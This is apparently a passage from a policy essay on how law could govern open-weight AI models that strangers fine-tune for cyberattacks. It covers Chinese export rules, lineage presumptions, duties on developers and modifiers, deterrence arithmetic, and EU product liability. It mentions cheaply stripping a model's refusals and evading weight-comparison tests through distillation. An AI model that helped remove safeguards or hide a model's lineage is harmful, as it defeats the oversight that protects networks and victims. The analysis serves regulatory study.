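The rules would exempt AI technology already in the public domain, including models with public weights. The commerce ministry has suggested automatic licences for new open releases, but the details remain unsettled. ChinaTalk warns that the exemption gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules take effect.

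The public comment period ended on 15 November, but on 1 December Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026) still described the measure as a draft whose final scope the government had yet to decide. Exporters of the listed technologies have nevertheless had to register their exports since 16 October, including those already under way on that date. The requirement covers foreign licensing of Chinese technology, and the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

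Some Chinese developers have already changed their models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the computer security functions of Hy4 before its release in November, and that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They link these changes to the draft, but Tencent's chief AI scientist cited safety, saying models were approaching the point where they could do real harm. Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told them removing attack material from training data was a cost-effective but imperfect way to protect open-weight models. Ding and Anderson give no test results for the altered models, so it is unclear how much ability the developers removed or how easily retraining could restore it.

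Alibaba went further and released its latest flagship Qwen model without weights, so it can still control access to the model, as Anthropic could in June.

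## Legal designs for a status that cannot be seen

Unlike Alibaba, the company in the home-server case gave up control of its model by publishing the weights. A stranger then fine-tuned a copy to attack computer networks, and someone else now runs that copy at home. Scholars and legislators have proposed several ways to write rules for such people. The proposals differ mainly in who they impose a duty on and how likely anyone is to notice a breach.

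### Presumptions from something officials can observe

A presumption lets an official establish a hidden fact by proving a more visible one, as the EU does with training compute. Williams and colleagues think such a criterion should track risk closely, be easy to measure and hard to game, and leave out most harmless cases.

An inspector who has only the file from the home server cannot tell how much compute was used to train the model, so legislators might base a rule on something the inspector can check, such as the number of weights, which is easy to count. An inspector who also has a copy of the original model can compare the two sets of weights to detect whether one model descends from the other, with almost no false alarms. A law could therefore presume that every descendant of a listed hazardous model is also hazardous until the descendant's owner proves otherwise.

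If the police seized the home server while investigating a break-in, they would not have to reconstruct the stranger's training run, because the presumption would require the owner to prove that the file was harmless. But the presumption would not have helped them find the server, and every firm that had fine-tuned the same original model for customer service would have to pay for tests to escape it.

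People also change their behavior to avoid such criteria. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) give the example of EU rules on genetically modified crops, which cover plants altered with recombinant DNA technology, a way of inserting chosen genes. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, and produced crops with commercially desirable traits that the rules did not cover. Some of these crops may be at least as risky as the regulated ones. A developer could similarly avoid a presumption based on descent by distilling a listed model into a new one, because tests that compare weights do not show that the two are related.

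Wang and colleagues would accept technical criteria such as compute only as a last resort. Regulators would first have to show that a rule about uses is impractical. The harm would have to be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of the technical rule would have to exceed its costs. A model that could help someone start a pandemic may meet these conditions, because punishing the culprit afterwards would not undo the damage.

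Hacker and Holweg propose a presumption that would help courts trace a fault to its source. Providers could deposit an unmodified copy of each model in a voluntary repository. After an accident, experts would run the same test on the original and modified versions to see which one produced the harmful output. If a provider had deposited nothing, courts would presume that the fault lay in its original model. The provider could rebut this with documents, or by showing its evidence to a neutral third party in confidence. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge that the presumption would need new legislation.

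Hacker and Holweg's repository would be most useful for hosted models. In the home-server case, the original weights are already public, and the missing copy is the stranger's. Hacker and Holweg would also create a voluntary registry for people who modify models, but someone training a model to break into networks would not join.

A presumption also determines who bears the harm when an object's status is unknown. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an object's use can make it a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A school that houses a command post can lose its protection and regain it when the soldiers leave. An attacker who doubts whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes is in military use must presume that it is not. The 2026 debate about attacks on data centres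 concerns a harder case, because one building can hold a hospital's records and an army's targeting software, and an outsider can't tell which machines do what.

A similar rule for AI models would leave an unidentified file alone until somebody produced evidence that it was dangerous. That would work well if nearly all derivatives were harmless, but it would also protect the home server. Legislators have more freedom to presume the worst about a model than a commander has about a building, because a mistaken air strike kills people, while a mistaken licence requirement causes delay and expense that an official can later correct. The protocol also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but nobody has a comparable duty to check what runs on a home server, or any practical way to do so.

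### Duties on the company that publishes the weights

Williams and colleagues recommend that any law on original developers should require them to consider how others might modify their models, identify which changes could raise the risk to an unacceptable level, and take feasible precautions. For a hosted model, these could include vetting customers, monitoring what they train it on, cutting off anyone who removes the safeguards, and capping fine-tuning at, say, 10% of the original training compute.

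Most of these measures are impractical once the weights are public, but before publication the company can test deliberately modified versions, filter its training data, leave a safety margin or decide against release. If it had found that a cheaply retrained version could attack well-defended networks, it could have withheld the weights, and the stranger would have had nothing to train. This protection doesn't depend on finding the stranger. It fails if the model was too small for the law to cover, if its developer was beyond the law's reach, or if the stranger used a method nobody knew at the time of release.

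Courts already apply a similar idea to ordinary products. Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio decision under which a manufacturer's failure to design against a foreseeable misuse can be a defect. Any AI developer can foresee that people will strip a model's refusals, but it is much harder to foresee that someone will train the model on a private collection of unpublished software flaws. A legislator could make the duty more definite by setting a budget, so that it covers, for example, every change a person could make with published methods and $100,000 of computing. That would include most changes made for a home server and exclude the work of a state laboratory.

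A company might also evade its duties by setting up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the law forbids the parent to do. Williams and colleagues suggest that whoever has economic control over the work should be held responsible, even if another firm carries it out.

People who favour open weights object that strict duties of this kind would end open release. Williams and colleagues accept much of this argument. Outside developers adapt models to fields that the original developer doesn't understand, find safety problems, and build defensive tools. Their number also grows quickly. Microsoft's service for using and adapting OpenAI's models had more than 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 and more than 18,000 by the end of that year. A developer that was responsible for every change would have good reason to forbid changes or keep its weights private, which would strengthen the largest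 companies. Customers would then depend on providers that could withdraw a model overnight, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026.

This is a strong argument against making developers responsible for every conceivable change, but a much weaker one against requiring them to try a few cheap, well-known attacks before release. OpenAI did considerably more than that with gpt-oss and still published the weights.

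### Duties on the person who changes the model

In March 2025, Williams and colleagues recommended voluntary guidance at first for people and companies that modify models, while governments investigate whether modified models are causing harm. They had found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modified models causing concrete harm, partly because the connection is so hard to prove. Modifiers range from individuals to multinational companies, and many lack the skill or information to assess what they have changed. If thousands of them had to submit safety arguments, a regulator would struggle to read each one properly.

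If the harm mounts, they would add narrow duties. These would apply to a modifier only if the original model was already regulated and he had knowingly altered its safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to think the change might create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a much higher score on hazardous tasks, or the use of a large amount of compute. The modifier would have to register and show either that the risk had stayed acceptable or that he had taken effective precautions.

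If the company's model was regulated, this test would cover a stranger who spent twenty cents on removing its refusals, whereas the EU's one-third test would not. The stranger knows what he did, so the duty applies to him even if nobody else can see the change. But he is supposed to report himself, and if he doesn't, the duty can't be enforced unless someone else detects what he did. If the original model was below the legal threshold, he would have no duty, however dangerous his version became. Williams and colleagues chose this limit because they want duties on modifiers to reinforce the existing rules without extending them to more models. Many of the uncensored models on Hugging Face would therefore not be covered.

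Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, would go further. Zhang argues that fine-tuning is "capability reconfiguration", an intervention that changes what the model does and how risky it is, and that the law wrongly treats it as an ordinary way of using a model. Liability would depend on who controls that intervention. The modifier would owe a duty of care for as long as the fine-tuning lasted, be separately responsible for the data, disclose risks and keep records. The modifier would also be responsible for new capabilities that were objectively foreseeable, even those the modifier had not foreseen. Zhang sees the EU's idea of substantial modification as a step in this direction, and finds that China's rules on generative AI lack a specific way to assign responsibility for fine-tuning.

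Whether liability depends on what someone knew or on what he should have foreseen matters most for honest firms. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on harmless customer-service conversations and accidentally weakens its refusals. If liability requires actual knowledge, the company is safe as long as it never tests the result, which gives it a reason not to test. Under an objective standard, a court could find that a careful company would have repeated the refusal tests, because researchers had published evidence of this side effect. The choice of standard makes little difference to the stranger, who deliberately trained his model to attack networks.

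A rule based on knowledge would not cover someone who runs the file at home and honestly believes it is an ordinary programming assistant, though a court can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A complaint can also give the person who receives it the required knowledge. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google had to act once it learned that its automatic search suggestions were defaming someone. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to treat language models in the same way. This works for a public service with an address for complaints, but nobody can complain to the owner of a home server they have never heard of.

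### Rules about acts

Wang and colleagues want most rules to cover applications and their consequences rather than the kind of model used. The same general-purpose model can write a children's story, draft a contract or screen tenants, and each use has its own dangers. The only features common to all these uses are technical ones, such as size and compute, which are little help in predicting any particular harm. Gardhouse and colleagues make a related argument about agents, that laws built around separate models or systems will probably miss risks that arise only when people use agents.

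A conduct rule has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the model's status. If the home server's owner breaks into a hospital's network, a prosecutor doesn't need to establish which model his was derived from or how much compute was used to train it. If the stranger gave him the model for that purpose, the law on assisting crime may cover the stranger too.

But a rule against breaking into networks punishes the attacker only after he has acted. Legislators can also forbid an earlier step. Williams and colleagues consider several duties for modifiers, including a ban on fine-tuning with data about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. They also describe a British bill from 2025 that would criminalise AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material. Rules like these can cover training on a private machine, however little compute it uses.

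The earlier the step towards harm that a law forbids, the more innocent people it covers. A toxicologist who trains a model on data about poisons may take exactly the same step as a would-be poisoner. To protect such researchers, a legislator can require proof of harmful intent or exempt people who hold a licence. Evidence of intent is hard to find on a private computer. An exemption would make the rule depend on a status again, this time the user's, but a laboratory can prove that it has a licence far more easily than an inspector can establish how a model was trained.

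### When a penalty is large enough to deter

Someone who weighs costs against benefits will obey a rule only if the expected penalty is larger than the gain from breaking it. If p is the probability of detection, F the penalty and G the gain, the condition is

p × F > G

Suppose someone can earn $10,000 by selling his model and has a 1% chance of being caught. To deter him, the penalty must exceed $10,000 / 0.01, or $1,000,000. If the chance of being caught were 10%, the penalty would only need to exceed $100,000.

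*Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026), a paper about contracts for expert services, cites a related formula from the economics of law enforcement, in which the best penalty equals the harm divided by the probability of detection. If the model does $50,000 of damage and the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty would be $5,000,000. Offenders would then pay, on average, for the damage they cause, and only someone who gained more than $50,000 would still find the offence worthwhile. The first formula suits an act that the legislator wants to stop altogether, while the second does not deter acts that bring more benefit than harm.

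Both formulas can produce a fine larger than the offender can pay. Lawyers call such an offender "judgment-proof", and Bauer refers to older work on the problem. If the stranger's assets are worth $50,000 in total, a fine of a million dollars deters him no more than one of $50,000. The expected fine would then outweigh his gain of $10,000 only if the chance of detection rose above 20%. The threat of prison can add to the deterrent, but it means little to a hacker whose own government protects him. Someone who wants to cause a disaster for its own sake may not care about fines or prison.

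Bauer also cites Craswell's finding that a single penalty multiplier no longer works when some offenders are easier to catch than others. Suppose a firm registers its models and keeps good records, giving the authorities a 50% chance of finding any breach. A penalty of $1,000,000, barely enough to deter the stranger, would cost this firm $500,000 on average for a breach that brought in the same $10,000. Some firms would give up lawful modifications for fear of an accidental breach. Making concealment a separate offence with its own penalty would reduce this problem, because a firm that concealed nothing would not face that penalty.

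The probability of detection depends on what the law forbids. Failing to register a model on a home server leaves almost no trace. A break-in leaves more, and if those traces raise the chance of detection to 5%, a penalty above $200,000 outweighs the same $10,000 gain. For computer crime, this favours rules about acts over rules about a model's status. Planning a biological attack leaves no such traces, so detection depends heavily on the people who supply the materials.

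### Sellers, hosts and cloud companies

Wang and colleagues suggest looking at the whole "risk chain", the steps from an intention to a harm. For a biological weapon, the chain runs from an idea to genetic data, a live organism, growth and testing, and release. Models can help with the early steps, but the later ones require hazardous materials, equipment and practical skill. Governments can require suppliers to screen orders, researchers to hold licences, and laboratories to control access.

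If the owner of the home server asks his model for a method and then orders genetic material, the supplier sees a name, an address and the requested sequence. The supplier can screen the order without knowing which model he used, or whether he used one. Screening could therefore stop a dangerous use of the home server even if nobody discovered the server.

Rules that rely on physical obstacles may not work indefinitely. Wang and colleagues warn that AI could combine several steps into one, reduce the time and cost, or find a route that uses readily available materials. A list of controlled sequences offers no protection against a method that uses none of them. Regulators would have to keep checking which physical obstacles their rules rely on and whether new models have weakened them.

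An attack on a computer network requires no such purchase. Hacker and Holweg would give hosts of AI models duties like those of online platforms, including moderation, public reporting and ways to flag harmful models. A host could then remove the stranger's file if he uploaded it, but it would never see a copy he handed over on a memory stick.

Cloud companies could check the identity of people who rent machines for fine-tuning, but it is hard to decide how large a rental should trigger a check. The longest attack on the filtered language models took 34 chip-hours, which would cost about $70 at $2 an hour. A threshold low enough to include it would also include students and small firms. An identity check would not reveal the purpose of the training, and letting cloud companies search their customers' files would expose much lawful private work.

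Software makers can protect their products without knowing anything about the attacker. Williams and colleagues mention the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for products with digital elements. Fixing a flaw in a router protects its owner from the home-server model, a hosted model or a human hacker, but it doesn't help people who keep using old equipment.

### What the EU's product liability law offers victims

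Civil liability lets injured people claim money and gives companies a reason to prevent injuries. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's revised law on defective products, expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that reach the EU market, or come into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. Member states have to write it into national law, and the 1985 directive continues to govern earlier products. A model released in 2025, such as gpt-oss, therefore remains under the old rules, but a substantially modified version supplied in 2027 would probably come under the new ones.

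Under the directive, a claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, taking into account its foreseeable uses and its ability to learn after release. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't exclusively professional, or the loss of private data. A patient injured because an attack shut down a hospital may therefore have a claim, but the hospital does not.

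Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into use commercially, counts as its manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part they did not affect. Deciding which modifications are substantial is difficult. If product safety law sets a threshold, the directive uses it. Otherwise, a change is substantial when it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

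Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act sets the threshold, so anyone who becomes a new provider under the Act also becomes a manufacturer. This is consistent, but if courts combined it with the Commission's one-third test, someone who stripped a model's refusals with little compute would be neither a provider nor a manufacturer. The directive's fallback definition has no compute threshold and would cover many more small changes.

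Under the fallback, a developer that had tested its model with the refusals removed would have foreseen that change, so the change might not count as substantial, and the person who made it might not become a manufacturer. Oddly, a developer that assessed risks more thoroughly would then share its liability with fewer modifiers.

Both routes depend on commercial activity. Giving software away can still be commercial, for example when a company offers a free model to attract customers. The directive excludes free and open-source software only if people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. The table applies these rules to variations on the home-server case, assuming that the stranger's changes are substantial and made the model defective.

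| Who supplies or uses the modified model | Who counts as its manufacturer | Possible claim under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger's business offers it to customers, free or for payment | The stranger's business | Against that business |
| The stranger gives it to a friend as a hobby, and the friend uses it privately | Nobody, because there was no commercial activity | None for the modification |
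| A firm builds the hobbyist's model into a product that it sells | The firm, as manufacturer of the whole product | Against the firm |

The company that published the original weights can defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it released the model. This defence fails if a substantial modification within the company's control caused the defect. "Control" includes authorising or consenting to a third party's modification, so a court might have to decide whether a licence that lets anyone change the model amounts to consent. If the original model was already defective, the company cannot reduce what it owes by pointing out that the person who modified it or an attacker contributed to the damage. A disclaimer in the company's licence does not limit the victim's claim either.

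The directive is most useful to someone who knows whom to sue but cannot see inside the product. Suppose a clinic uses an assistant that a firm built by fine-tuning an open-weight model, and a patient is injured after it gives bad advice. Once the patient shows that his claim is plausible, the court can order the firm to disclose relevant evidence, such as its training records and test results, while protecting trade secrets. If the firm refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

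The firm may also hand over records that no patient could understand. If the case remains excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity, and the patient shows that a defect or its causal role is likely, the court must presume it. The firm can still rebut the presumption. So a company gains little by keeping poor records of how it changed a model, because the gaps can count against it. This gives firms, at least those that expect to appear in court, a practical reason to keep the records Zhang proposes.

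None of this helps a victim who has no one to sue. If nobody can identify a responsible business in the EU, the victim can ask a distributor to name one or to name its own supplier, and a distributor that does not do so within a month becomes liable itself. The same applies to some online marketplaces where consumers buy from traders, but it does not seem to cover a site where hobbyists share free files. The three-year limit for bringing a claim starts only when the victim knows, or should know, who is responsible, but the right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market.

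The directive also suits accidents better than attacks. The model on the home server broke into a network as its owner intended, so the victim would have to argue that the public is entitled to expect models that resist such use. Other harms, such as defamation and discrimination, fall under national law. Hacker and Holweg note that claimants there usually have to prove fault, except in discrimination cases. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make proving fault easier, but later withdrew it.

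The European Union's directive allows member states to compensate victims through national schemes, preferably without using public revenue, when no one is liable or the liable person cannot pay. Such a scheme could pay someone injured by the home-server model even if nobody ever found the stranger. The victim would presumably still have to show that a defective product caused the injury, which is hard without the file.
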